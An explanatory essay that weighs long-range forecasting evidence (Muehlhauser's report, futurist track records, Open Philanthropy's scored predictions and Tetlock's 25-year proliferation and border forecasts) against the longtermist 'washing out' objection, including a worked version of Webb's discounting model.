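# Long-range forecasting accuracy as evidence on whether the effects of actions wash out

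## What it means for long-run effects to wash out

Longtermism is the view that in many decisions the best option is the one whose expected effects on the very long-run future are best or nearly so. The very long run usually means the period starting about a century from now. The expected value of an option's effects is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For example, a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of £3.

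The case for the view rests on how many people could live in the future. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for the billion years or so that the Earth stays habitable, with ten billion people living in each century. That gives an expected future population of at least 100 trillion. Greaves and MacAskill (2021) calculate in *The case for strong longtermism* that, with that many lives at stake, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point is worth as much as saving a million people. An option's very slight effect on the far future can therefore outweigh anything it does for people alive now.

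An obvious objection to trying to improve the far future is that the world is too complicated for anyone to foresee what an action will do in several decades, let alone several centuries, so people should work on the near future, where they can see what their actions do. Greaves and colleagues state the objection in much these terms and concede it for many actions. Critics can support it with research on forecasting, which measures how well people predict events and how their accuracy changes with the forecast horizon, the time between making a forecast and the date its outcome is known. How much that research supports the objection depends on what the objection claims, and writers use the phrase "washing out" for more than one claim.

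### Cancelling and fading

An action's long-run effects wash out when the possible good and bad effects nearly cancel in its expected value, because nobody can predict whether the effects will be good or bad. In *The scope of longtermism*, Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might crash into the future founder of a world government, or into her chief opponent. Either crash could matter enormously, but before the trip they are about equally likely, so they add nearly equal and opposite amounts to the expected value of driving.

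An action's long-run effects can nearly cancel and still outweigh its near-term effects. Suppose an action has a 1% chance of doing a million units of good in the far future and a 0.99% chance of doing a million units of harm. Ninety-nine percent of the expected good cancels, leaving 100 units. If the action's near-term effects come to 5 units, the far-future effects still matter more. If the stakes are as large as longtermists describe, the cancellation has to be very close to complete before near-term effects outweigh long-run ones.

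Washing out in this sense concerns what people can know when they choose, so it is compatible with huge actual effects. Thorstad notes that Rome's sack of Carthage changed the course of Western civilization, yet even today it is very hard to say whether the change was for good or ill. Greaves and MacAskill also distinguish actual effects from expected ones. They reject the idea that actual effects dwindle away, and treat the claim about expected effects as the serious challenge.

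A different claim is that effects physically fade. The standard example is the American bombing of Japan in the Second World War, which destroyed about half the built-up area of the median targeted city. In a 2002 paper, Davis and Weinstein compared the wartime losses of about 300 Japanese cities with their later growth, and found that the typical city had regained its former relative size within 15 years of the war's end. Even Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed at least a fifth of the residents, returned to its prewar growth trend. An observer in 1945 could have been quite sure that the bomb would reduce Hiroshima's population, but that effect went away. This differs from the Carthage case, where the effect lasted but its direction was unclear.

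Population is only one kind of effect, and the bombing also helped to end a war. Broadstreet's *Legacies of Wartime Destruction* reports that studies of other long-term consequences of wartime bombing have had mixed findings. But this debate belongs to economic history, and a forecaster's track record does little to settle it.

Fading and cancellation are easy to confuse because Greaves and MacAskill's "washing-out hypothesis" covers both. The hypothesis is that the difference in expected value between two options shrinks with time, fast enough that near-term effects dominate, and either fading or cancellation would make it shrink. Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, uses "washout" for a different idea, that a small chance of infinitely many good and bad effects swamps every finite effect. His argument would hold even if forecasters were very accurate.

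### Lock-in

Lock-in means entering a state, such as extinction or an entrenched regime, that lasts for a very long time. Some authors call this an "attractor state", and Greaves and MacAskill call it a "persistent state". Greaves and colleagues illustrate it with a golf ball on a windy putting green. While the ball is on the turf, it rolls about, and nobody can predict where it will be in an hour. Once it drops into a hole, it stays there. Someone who can tip the ball towards one hole in the next minute can therefore predictably affect where it will be next week.

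Many authors use "lock-in" only for institutions and values. *what is lock in*, a survey of definitions from the group Formation Research, records that William MacAskill's 2022 book applies the term to an ideology or value system that takes over some or all of the world and persists. Lukas Finnveden, by contrast, counts any property of the world that will very probably hold for a very long time. The survey's own definition is broad enough to include the Great Wall of China. Under the narrow usage, extinction is not lock-in but a separate exception to washing out. The broad usage suits the question of predictability better, since extinction and an immortal dictatorship would both escape washing out by persisting.

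Lasting effects are only one condition for an action to matter in the long run. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) adds that the outcome must depend on what people do, and that it must change the expected value of the future in a predictable way. Someone who has no idea whether a regime would be better or worse than its rival has no reason to help it win, even if it might last a million years.

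### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the objection runs as follows.

1. The accuracy of forecasts falls as the forecast horizon grows.
2. So, far enough ahead, the effects of present actions become unpredictable.
3. Unpredictable effects cancel in expected value.
4. Lock-in is the exception: an action that helps bring about or avert a lasting state can have predictable effects for as long as the state lasts.

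If all four hold, near-term effects should decide every choice that does not bear on lock-in.

Most of the evidence in the debate bears on premise 1. In a 2019 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser looked for past forecasts with horizons of ten years or more and asked what we can learn from them. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies expert judgment, measured how accuracy changes with the horizon. Premise 2 needs further support, because forecasting what will happen is different from forecasting what an action will change. No track record can establish premise 3, which is a principle about how to assign probabilities in ignorance. Premise 4 depends on history and on technical and political arguments about how long a state could last.

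"Accuracy" in premise 1 usually means one of two scores. One is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over forecasts, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that did not, with ties counting half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a forecaster gave 70% and 40% to two events that happened, and 50% and 20% to two that did not, three of the four possible pairings are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Halving all four probabilities would change the Brier score but not the AUC, which depends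 only on their order.

### Webb's model

Duncan Webb (2021), in *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, turned the reasoning of premises 1 to 3 into a formula. Imagine an altruist who cares equally about every year of the future and who has an estimate of the good an option will do in each year. The estimate for year t equals the true effect plus a random error. The errors average out to zero, but their variance f(t), a measure of their spread, grows as t grows. The altruist also has a prior, meaning a view held before seeing the estimate, about how much good the option does in any year. The prior is a bell curve with variance σ² and its centre at zero. Under Bayes' rule, the altruist should then multiply the estimate for year t by

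D(t) = 1 / (1 + f(t)/σ²).

When the error variance equals the prior variance, D is one half, and an estimate of 50 units counts as 25. When the error variance is nine times the prior variance, the same estimate counts as 5. The formula comes from *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2022), which uses it to explain why perfectly patient people, who see the future less clearly than the present, can behave as if they cared less about it.

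Webb compares two options with the same cost. One, such as handing out bed nets against malaria, has an estimated benefit of 100 units a year for years 0 to 70. The other has an estimated benefit of 50 units a year from year 200 to year 1,000. At face value, the long-term option is better, with a total benefit of 40,000 units compared with 7,000.

Suppose the error variance grows in proportion to time, so that f(t)/σ² = at, where a sets how fast the variance grows. The discounted benefits then add up to (100/a) × ln(1 + 70a) for the near-term option and (50/a) × ln((1 + 1,000a)/(1 + 200a)) for the long-term one, where ln is the natural logarithm.

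| a | Year in which an estimate counts for half | Near-term option | Long-term option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | about 6,770 | about 25,500 |
| 0.014 | 71 | about 4,900 | about 4,900 |
| 0.1 | 10 | about 2,080 | about 785 |

These values of a are illustrations. Webb does not estimate a and calls the shape of f(t) an empirical question. The break-even row shows that the long-term option in this example is better if an estimate of an action's effects takes more than about 71 years to lose half its weight, and worse if it takes less.

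A longtermist might answer that the benefits need not stop in year 1,000. With a = 0.1, the long-term option overtakes the near-term one if its 50 units a year continue until about year 13,400. If they never stop, their total value is infinite, however large a is, because the discounted benefits shrink too slowly for their sum to converge. The total stays finite only if error variance grows faster than in proportion to time. If it grows with the square of time, and estimates still lose half their weight by year 10, then 50 units a year from year 200 onward, forever, are worth about 25 units in total. So even strong evidence that accuracy falls with the horizon would not settle whether long-run effects wash out, because that also depends on how fast accuracy falls and on the shape of the curve over spans that nobody has been able to observe.

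The model depends on two assumptions. The first is that the prior is centred on zero, which is a mathematical statement of premise 3. The model therefore assumes cancellation and calculates how quickly it sets in. Thorstad defends this kind of prior by arguing that someone who knows nothing about an action's long-term value has no reason to lean either way, and that later evidence is usually too weak to change their estimate much.

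In Gabaix and Laibson's general version, however, a noisy estimate shrinks towards the mean of the prior, which need not be zero. Suppose the altruist initially expects options like the long-term one to do an average of 2 units of good a year, and keeps the prior mean for the near-term option at zero. With a = 0.1, the long-term option's benefits between years 200 and 1,000 then come to about 2,350 units instead of 785, which is enough to make it the better option. If both options had the same prior mean, its value would not affect the gap between them. The critic must therefore claim that people have no grounds, before making any detailed estimate, for expecting one kind of action to do more long-run good than another. This is much more contestable than the claim that the future is hard to predict.

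The other assumption is that there is no lock-in. Webb lets the error grow forever, which suits a world that keeps changing, but acknowledges that the model fits attractor states badly. If humanity dies out in 2100, for example, a forecast that nobody will be alive in 3100 is about as safe as the same forecast for 2200. Take a = 0.1 again, but suppose the world settles into a lasting state by year 100 and the error variance stops growing there. D then stays at 1/11, and the long-term option is worth about 3,640 units, against 2,080 for the near-term option. If the world takes until year 200 to settle, the long-term option is worth only about 1,900 units and the near-term option is better. Even this version assumes that the state never ends once entered. The philosopher Christian Tarsney has built a model that drops that assumption and lets later events undo the effect.

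## What Muehlhauser's report found about past long-range forecasts

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, wanted a proper track record for forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, so that Open Philanthropy could judge how far to rely on such forecasts. People who argue about whether long-range forecasting works usually cite anecdotes instead, either old predictions that look prescient or embarrassing failures.

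Muehlhauser looked for studies that had scored large collections of old forecasts. An experiment in which forecasters tried different methods on many kinds of question would be the best source, but it would take at least ten years to produce a result. He found a few such studies, including Richard Albright's 2002 assessment of technology predictions from the 1960s, a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, and Kott and Perconti's 2018 study of military technology forecasts with horizons of 20 to 30 years, but all of them had serious gaps. He then collected old forecasts to score himself, but decided that the results would not be worth the effort. Finally, he commissioned the team behind the 2013 study, which had unusually transparent methods, to do a new study of long-range forecasts alone, Mullins (2018).

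The team registered its plan in advance and aimed to check at least 400 long-range forecasts against what happened. According to notes that Open Philanthropy published with the report, Muehlhauser chose the source documents by skimming for authors who were trying to say what was likely, not just what was possible, and who had forecast changes at least ten years away. He preferred authors who had also put in real effort, expressed varying degrees of confidence, and written for a serious audience such as a national government. The sample therefore leans towards careful forecasters.

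The scoring was the biggest problem. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. In 1975, for example, forecasters correctly described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. But the stations already had those antennas in 1972, so the study recorded a miss with an error of 13 years. A 1978 forecast put the share of Canadian women in work in 1990 at 55.2%, and the true figure was 58.5%. The study also counted this as a miss, because the share had first reached 55% in 1985, outside the study's allowed margin.

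Other forecasts were not about when something would happen, such as the forecast that fusion power would not be a significant energy source in 2000. Mullins gave many of these a timing error of zero, then compared the overall success rate with that of random guesses about timing, which makes little sense for such forecasts. Muehlhauser quotes no overall success rate from the study, and in his notes he advises against drawing major conclusions from it. He suggests that someone could score the same forecasts again with a better method.

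### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser gives seven reasons why past forecasting exercises teach so little, starting with vague wording. By contrast, one forecast from 1972 was specific enough to check. Forecasters expected the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air to reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It was about 370 that year and reached 380 around five years later. Judges might disagree about whether this was a miss or a near miss, but they would agree about what the forecast meant.

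Forecasters in 1964 predicted that a central data store "with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the decade in which the forecast came true depends on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of users. Research into the history of computing would not settle which of these the forecasters meant.

A precise forecast can be hard to check because the data needed may be private, unreliable or missing when the forecast comes due. For example, a 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million. Mullins's team found two sources for the true figure, but they gave substantially different numbers, and one included only people aged 15 and over.

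The next two obstacles are that forecasters rarely stated probabilities and that there is usually no baseline to compare the forecasts with. A hit rate means very little without both. In *The Year 2000*, a famous 1967 work of futurism, for example, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright asked eight experts to rate each prediction from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"). About 45% had an average rating of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

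If Kahn and Wiener had given every item on the list a 45% chance, their probabilities would have matched the hit rate exactly, for a Brier score of about 0.25. If they had given every item a 90% chance, the same 45 hits would have produced a Brier score of 0.45, far worse than answering 50% every time. They gave no probabilities for individual items, but wrote that a responsible person could call each innovation very likely, and that they agreed for 90 to 95% of the list. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to arrive, which would make them hugely overconfident. He concedes that the sentence could also mean only that they thought each of those innovations was likely.

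Stated probabilities alone would still not show whether the forecasters knew anything that others didn't. Someone who gives a fair coin a 50% chance of landing heads is perfectly calibrated but has no special knowledge. To separate skill from easy questions, a researcher needs to know how well a simple method, such as polling educated people at the time or extending a straight line through past data, would have done on the same questions. Muehlhauser found no such poll for *The Year 2000*. Its best-rated predictions include "pervasive business use of computers", and it is hard to tell now how obvious that looked in 1967.

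Forecasters also had weak incentives to be accurate, because most exercises had no concrete plan to check the forecasts. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent exercises ever checked them. Bad forecasts from such an exercise may therefore reflect a lack of care more than a limit on foresight. When one method beat another, researchers could seldom say why, because they had not assigned methods to forecasters at random.

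The last obstacle is that even a very good study of other people might be weak evidence of how accurately Open Philanthropy's staff forecast. The staff write their forecasts quickly, often about events with no clear base rate, meaning a record of how often such events happen in comparable cases. That should make them less accurate than the forecasters in a careful study. But many have had calibration training, and some grants depend on long-run trends continuing, which may be easier to predict than elections. In any case, Muehlhauser had found no study of varied long-range forecasts that avoided the other six obstacles. Tetlock's projects came closest, but the results available in 2019 mostly covered horizons of five years or less.

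### What follows from an uninformative record

Muehlhauser's main finding is that it is difficult to learn much of value from past long-range forecasting exercises. This finding is about the quality of the evidence, not the ability of forecasters. Critics of longtermism, including Thorstad, cite these track-record studies, and a critic could mistake the lack of evidence that long-range forecasting works for evidence that it doesn't. A defender could also wrongly treat the lack of demonstrated failure as permission to carry on.

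The record supports neither inference. If most old forecasts were too vague to score, the record would look much the same whether the forecasters had been good or bad, so it should barely change anyone's mind. It also gives no estimate of a, the parameter in Webb's model that sets how fast estimates of an action's effects lose their weight. Premise 1 of the washing-out argument, that accuracy falls as the horizon grows, may well be true, but it needs support from other evidence. Anyone who wants to spend money based on a forecast about 2100 also needs some other reason to trust it.

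One reader of the report, a former prediction-market trader, replied that there is no general answer to whether long-range forecasting is feasible. It is nearly certain that the Sun will exist in ten years, but nobody can predict how a coin will land on a given day ten years from now. A study's average accuracy therefore depends on its mix of questions. This seems right. A critic could not use an overall hit rate of 40% to show that long-run effects wash out, because the few questions that matter most for the long run might be among the easy ones. They might equally be among the hopeless ones, so a defender can't rely on successful population forecasts either. Sorting questions by how predictable they are would be more useful than another overall average.

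### Scoring the futurists

*The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (Karnofsky 2022) took a simpler approach. Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, was defending the idea that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and wanted to know whether people who think about distant technology are hopeless at predicting it. He asked the consultancy Arb Research to score non-fiction predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. These writers are famous for their stories, so choosing them avoids selecting people who are famous for having been right. Arb searched about a third of their non-fiction for predictions. The table below gives the totals for predictions with horizons of 30 years or more. The last column is recalculated with every ambiguous case counted as a miss.

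| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate, ambiguous cases left out | Hit rate, ambiguous cases counted as misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky concludes that Asimov looks impressive, Heinlein looks bad and Clarke is somewhere in between. He thinks the group did about as well as one might expect from thoughtful people making a modest effort. He admits that there is no clear benchmark for a "fine" record, and invites readers to judge the predictions for themselves.

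Most of the obstacles Muehlhauser described remain in Arb's data. Few of the predictions had a clear date, so Arb usually assigned the others the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions. Only 25 of the 458 predictions in the table were about technology, had a definite date and scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for difficulty. Arb did not record how confident the writers were, and the writers had little reason to be careful.

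The difficulty ratings are the closest thing to a baseline. They are guesses, made decades later, about how far each prediction departed from conventional wisdom. Leaving out ambiguous cases, Clarke got 58% of his difficult predictions right, compared with 47% overall, and Asimov got 48%, compared with 44% overall. Higher accuracy on difficult predictions is odd if the ratings measure difficulty well, although the samples are small. Heinlein got only one of 17 right.

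Karnofsky also cites two assessments of predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil published in 1999. The predictions about 2009 were true or weakly true roughly as often as they were false or weakly false. False predictions about 2019 outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. This is a rare comparison of one forecaster at two horizons, and it is consistent with premise 1. But the two sets contain different predictions, and those about 2019 may have done worse because they were bolder.

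The programmer Dan Luu reached a much less favourable verdict. *[Linkpost] Dan Luu* (Linch 2022) summarises his argument that the futurists' record is quite bad overall, and that this counts against present-day longtermist attempts at long-range prediction. Luu took futurists from Wikipedia's list and graded their predictions strictly as written. None of those with enough clear predictions to score got more than about 10% right. Luu gave Kurzweil 7% on a list of predictions for which Kurzweil's admirers had credited him with 86%.

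Some of the gap between Luu and Karnofsky comes from their choice of futurists, but a spread from 86% to 7% on one list has to come from the grading. That is the problem of vague wording again, and strict grading does not solve it. A strict grader turns doubtful cases into failures and a lenient one turns them into successes, and neither learns what the forecaster meant. Luu's scores also lack stated probabilities and a baseline, so a 10% hit rate on wild predictions might show more foresight than a 60% hit rate on safe ones. (Luu argues that Kurzweil's few successes were mostly safe.)

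Karnofsky expects current forecasts about AI to do better than the science fiction writers did, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them and use explicit probabilities. Luu thinks accuracy depends on deep knowledge of the subject, and that adding probabilities to a weak model does not help. Either could be right, and we can't tell which from either set of scores, since nobody varied effort or expertise while holding the questions fixed.

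### Open Philanthropy's own forecasts

Muehlhauser's report ended with a plan to keep making numerical forecasts about grants and to learn from the results. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) published the scores. By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, such as a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two more European countries by 2018. Of these, 743 had come due and been scored as true or false.

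The average Brier score was 0.217, a little better than the 0.25 that comes from answering 50% every time. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, a set of slides on the same data, breaks the score into three parts:

0.217 = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250.

The 0.004 measures miscalibration, the gap between stated probabilities and how often the events happened. The 0.037 measures resolution, how well the forecasts separated events that happened from events that didn't. Because about half the predicted events happened, perfect resolution would be 0.25. So the staff mostly knew how uncertain they should be, but could not tell very well which predictions would come true.

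Prieto found no clear relationship between a prediction's accuracy and its horizon. The evidence is a chart that doesn't give separate scores for short and long horizons. Of the 2,850 predictions, 49% had a horizon of two years or less and only 13% had one of four years or more. Prieto suggests that staff may avoid long-range questions that look hard, which would hide any decline in accuracy at longer horizons. The staff member who made a prediction usually also scored it. According to the slides, some questions were vague, and others went unscored because finding the answer would have taken too much work.

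None of these scores is for a long-range forecast, so they cannot be used to answer Muehlhauser's question. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the start of the practice to early 2016, so the oldest predictions were about six years old in March 2022. Open Philanthropy also commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from the forecasting platform Metaculus in 2019, and these have the same limitation. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reports that 69 of them had resolved by June 2023, at most about four years after the forecasts began.

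The funder is now called Coefficient Giving, and its grantmakers still make probabilistic predictions. It closed its separate fund for forecasting work in March 2026. The latest scores it has published for its own forecasts are from 2022, and its first ten-year forecasts, made in early 2016, could not have come due before 2026.

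## How fast accuracy falls as forecasts reach further ahead

Many people claim that experts forecast little better than chance beyond about five years. Philip Tetlock and a co-author wrote in *Foreign Policy*, as quoted on the blog Farnam Street, that most experts predicting events five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". If that were true of every kind of question, premise 1 of the washing-out argument would need little further support.

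The claim goes back to the research behind Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. According to the online magazine Cato Unbound, Tetlock recruited about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists. He asked them for probabilities on questions such as whether a country's ruling party would keep its majority, or whether its economic growth would speed up. The forecasts looked from one to 25 years ahead. By 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, and none of the 25-year ones, so Tetlock could only compare forecasts of one or two years with "long-term" forecasts that mostly looked three to five years ahead.

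Accuracy fell modestly between short-term forecasts (one or two years) and long-term ones (three to five years), according to scores in a footnote to Muehlhauser's report for Open Philanthropy. Experts' short-term forecasts captured roughly 16% of the variation in outcomes, and their long-term forecasts roughly 13%. For people forecasting outside their own field, the figures were 14% and 13%. Someone who could not tell likely events from unlikely ones would capture none. At both horizons, the stated probabilities missed the true frequencies by about 15 percentage points. Long-term forecasts were therefore closer to chance but still better than chance, and short-term forecasts were not very accurate to begin with.

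We can infer almost nothing about longer horizons from these scores. If the shorter-range and longer-range forecasts had average horizons of 1.5 and 4 years, a straight line through the experts' scores would reach zero about 13 years out, and one through the non-experts' scores about 30 years out. Neither number is reliable, but the gap between them shows that many different curves would fit the 2005 data.

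In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner wrote that there was no evidence that anyone could predict geopolitics or economics ten years out "beyond the excruciatingly obvious". In 2023, Tetlock and three co-authors wrote that the 2005 project had not shown forecasting beyond three or five years to be futile, and had "presented no data bearing directly on that controversy". The two statements are compatible, since hardly anyone had looked for evidence of skill at ten years, but readers could easily take the first to mean that people had looked and found none.

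Tetlock's next large study, the Good Judgment Project, mostly used horizons of one to six months. One of its unpublished reports, which Muehlhauser cites, charts AUC against the time left before each question closed. At about 375 days, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. "Superforecasters", whom the project had selected for their accuracy, did substantially better than chance and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thinks this result is at least compatible with accuracy declining fairly slowly over longer horizons.

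The chart is hard to extrapolate, partly because a question can become easier as its deadline approaches. "Will there be a coup by the end of December?" covers a whole year for someone who answers in January, but only a month for someone who answers in late November. The later forecast would probably be more accurate even if coups were no easier to predict one month ahead than twelve.

### Forecasts made 25 years ahead

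Better evidence comes from a side project of Tetlock's. In 1988 and 1997, he asked small groups of forecasters some questions with horizons of 5, 10 and 25 years, and by 2022 he could score all the forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both groups estimated how likely each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, was to declare itself a nuclear power and confirm it with a test explosion. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about whether borders would change through secession, war or negotiation. The researchers counted people as specialists if they had worked or published on the topic. There were four proliferation specialists in 1988, and 11 proliferation specialists and nine border specialists in 1997.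 The others were well-educated generalists.

Over 25 years, 12% of the proliferation questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report forecasting accuracy as AUC in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to commentators. "Meliorism" is their name for the view that some long-range forecasting is possible. Between the 5-year and 25-year forecasts, AUC on the proliferation questions fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for specialists and from 0.93 to 0.89 for generalists. On the border questions, it fell from 0.86 to 0.75, and specialists had no clear advantage.

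Even 0.75 is far better than what ordinary forecasters in the Good Judgment Project managed about one year ahead. The border forecasters were probably not much more talented. They answered different questions, which seems to have affected their accuracy more than forecasting 24 years further ahead did.

On borders, the average Brier score worsened from 0.06 at 5 years to 0.15 at 25. But more borders change in 25 years than in 5, and this raises the score even for a forecaster who knows nothing about individual countries. A forecaster who knows only the base rate, p, and gives that probability every time has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which rises as p moves from zero towards one half. Each average score should therefore be compared with the score of this base-rate forecast at the same horizon.

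| Forecasts | Horizon | Forecasters' Brier score | Base-rate forecast's Brier score | Forecasters' advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, specialists | 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | none visible |
| | 10 years | 0.03 | 0.09 | about two thirds |
| | 25 years | 0.05 | 0.10 | about half |
| Proliferation, generalists | 5 years | 0.03 | 0.02 | negative |
| | 10 years | 0.06 | 0.09 | about a third |
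| | 25 years | 0.08 | 0.10 | about a fifth |
| Borders, both groups | 5 years | 0.06 | 0.09 | about a third |
| | 10 years | 0.07 | 0.11 | about a third |
| | 25 years | 0.15 | 0.17 | about an eighth |

The last column shows the share of the base-rate forecast's error that the forecasters avoided. It is approximate because it was calculated from rounded scores. The 5-year proliferation rows mean little, because only one of the 42 forecast outcomes was a new nuclear power. The other rows show a real decline in accuracy between 10 and 25 years, steepest for borders. The forecasters still beat the base-rate forecast at 25 years, even though that forecast had the unfair advantage of using the actual frequency of changes.

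Some of the error at 25 years also came from how people made their forecasts. Averaging several people's forecasts improved accuracy most at the longest horizon, which suggests that much of the disagreement there was random noise. People also tended to underestimate how risk builds up. A steady 20% risk in each five-year period adds up to 36% over 10 years and 67% over 25, but most people who gave a country at least a 10% risk over five years raised their estimates too little for longer periods. Better methods could correct both problems, so these scores probably understate how predictable the events were.

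### How much the 25-year results show

The researchers chose these topics to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success. Both topics change slowly, and Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that critics can attribute the success to easy questions in a calm period of history. For example, few people who followed the news in 1997 would have expected Sweden or Brazil to test a nuclear weapon. But the specialists still beat the generalists on the harder cases alone. On average, the specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea a 71% to 75% chance of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, while the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. The specialists also gave Iran a 52% chance, though it did not become a declared nuclear power in that time.

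The probability scale was crude as well. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and were told to round anything below 5% down to zero. Zeros made up 65% of all answers. The study therefore cannot show whether anyone could tell a 3% risk from a 0.01% risk, and longtermist arguments often depend on probabilities this small.

A more serious problem is that the questions were cumulative. Forecasters judged whether something would happen at any point within 25 years, so a correct 25-year forecast might have been about an event in the following year. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, one year after the second group made its forecasts, and this counts as a success at all three horizons.

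All the positive outcomes in the proliferation data came from three countries. India and Pakistan tested in 1998 and North Korea in 2006, so no new nuclear power appeared more than 18 years after a forecast. For the 1997 group, the 10-year and 25-year questions had the same positive outcomes. The longer horizon added only North Korea for the 1988 group, which had only four specialists. The small drop in the specialists' AUC, from 0.98 to 0.97, is therefore weak evidence that they could foresee events 20 years away. They deserve some credit for saying that most countries would not acquire nuclear weapons over 25 years, though many of those answers were easy.

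The border questions are a better test of distant events. Judging by the base rates, five of the nine changes came within 10 years, and the four that came later seem to have been hard to foresee. In their 10-year forecasts, generalists gave the five earlier changes an average of 46%, but their 25-year forecasts for all nine averaged 41%. The probability of a change within a period should not fall as the period gets longer, so the four later changes can have received at most about 35% on average, compared with 14% for borders that never changed. The forecasters may still have had some idea of where the later changes would happen, but much less than the overall AUC suggests.

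In this study, forecasters' errors grew 2.5 times as fast for borders as for proliferation. Base rates don't explain the difference, since the base-rate forecast's score rose by about 0.08 on both topics. But the border forecasters had to anticipate four late events, and the proliferation forecasters only one. Borders may be harder to predict, or late events may be harder on any topic, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

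### Extending the curve to 100 years

Tetlock and colleagues also fitted a curve to the scores at 5, 10 and 25 years and extended it to 50 and 100 years. On this projection, proliferation specialists would still comfortably beat a coin flip (forecasting 50% every time, which scores 0.25) at 100 years. Border forecasters would fall to that level shortly after the 50-year mark.

A coin flip can be a very weak benchmark. At 25 years, the border forecasters' score of 0.15 was much better than the coin flip's 0.25, but close to the base-rate forecast's 0.17. On proliferation, someone who answered "no" every time would have scored 0.12. The coin flip becomes a fairer benchmark only if about half the events eventually happen. If countries kept going nuclear at the rate seen in the study, about 40% of the candidates would do so within a century, and the base-rate forecast would score 0.24. But none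 of the candidates did so between 2006 and 2022. If that continues, always answering "no" will remain much better than a coin flip, and beating the coin flip will be very little evidence of forecasting skill.

The choice of curve matters too. The researchers used the formula

Brier score at time t = 1 / (1 + (t/α)^(−β)),

where α and β are positive numbers chosen to fit the data. The formula starts at zero and approaches 1 as t grows. But a score of 1 belongs to someone who is always certain and always wrong, and ignorance alone does not produce that, since anyone can match the coin flip. The projection therefore shows what would happen if a particular curve continued to four times the longest horizon in the data. It gives no independent evidence about the year 2100.

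### One nuclear war would reverse the ranking

In 1997, Tetlock also asked how likely it was that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Proliferation specialists gave average probabilities of 5%, 11%, 29% and 40%, and the other forecasters gave 13%, 18%, 30% and 42%. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in the first 25 years, so the specialists had a better average Brier score, 0.01 against 0.06 for the others.

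Tetlock and colleagues then asked what the scores would have been if history had gone differently. If a nuclear war had happened between 1997 and 2007, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the others 0.73. If one had happened between 2007 and 2022, the scores would have been 0.40 and 0.37. The specialists would have come out worse in both cases. This follows from how the scores are calculated, since giving a catastrophe a lower probability improves a forecaster's score only if the catastrophe doesn't happen.

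The absence of nuclear war from 1997 to 2022 is also weak evidence about which group was right. The chance of no nuclear war in those 25 years was 89% if the true risk was 11%, and 82% if it was 18%. Someone who was undecided between these two estimates in 1997 should now favour the lower one by only about 52 to 48. Extinction and other lasting catastrophes are even harder to learn about this way, because they are rare or unprecedented and some would leave nobody to score the forecasts. The two groups nearly agreed at 50 and 100 years, so knowing which had the better record would hardly change anyone's estimate for 2097.

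### Why some subjects stay predictable

*What is predictable?* (Treisman 2024), a commentary on the study, proposes that predictability depends on "causal regularity", meaning how consistently the same causes lead to the same result. As Tetlock and colleagues describe his argument, a country needs certain technical means and political motives to build a bomb, and specialists can list them, whereas borders change for many reasons that vary from case to case. Expertise helps most when the causes are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone already knows them.

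Treisman gives the example of economic development's effect on democracy, which he finds easier to forecast over long periods than short ones. If he is right, accuracy does not always fall as forecasts reach further ahead. Chance events can hide the effect of a slow, steady cause in any one year, but the effect can become clear over decades. However, his explanation came after the results. To test it, researchers would need to rate the regularity of causes on many topics before seeing how well anyone had predicted them. Otherwise, they could easily call causes regular just because the outcomes turned out to be predictable.

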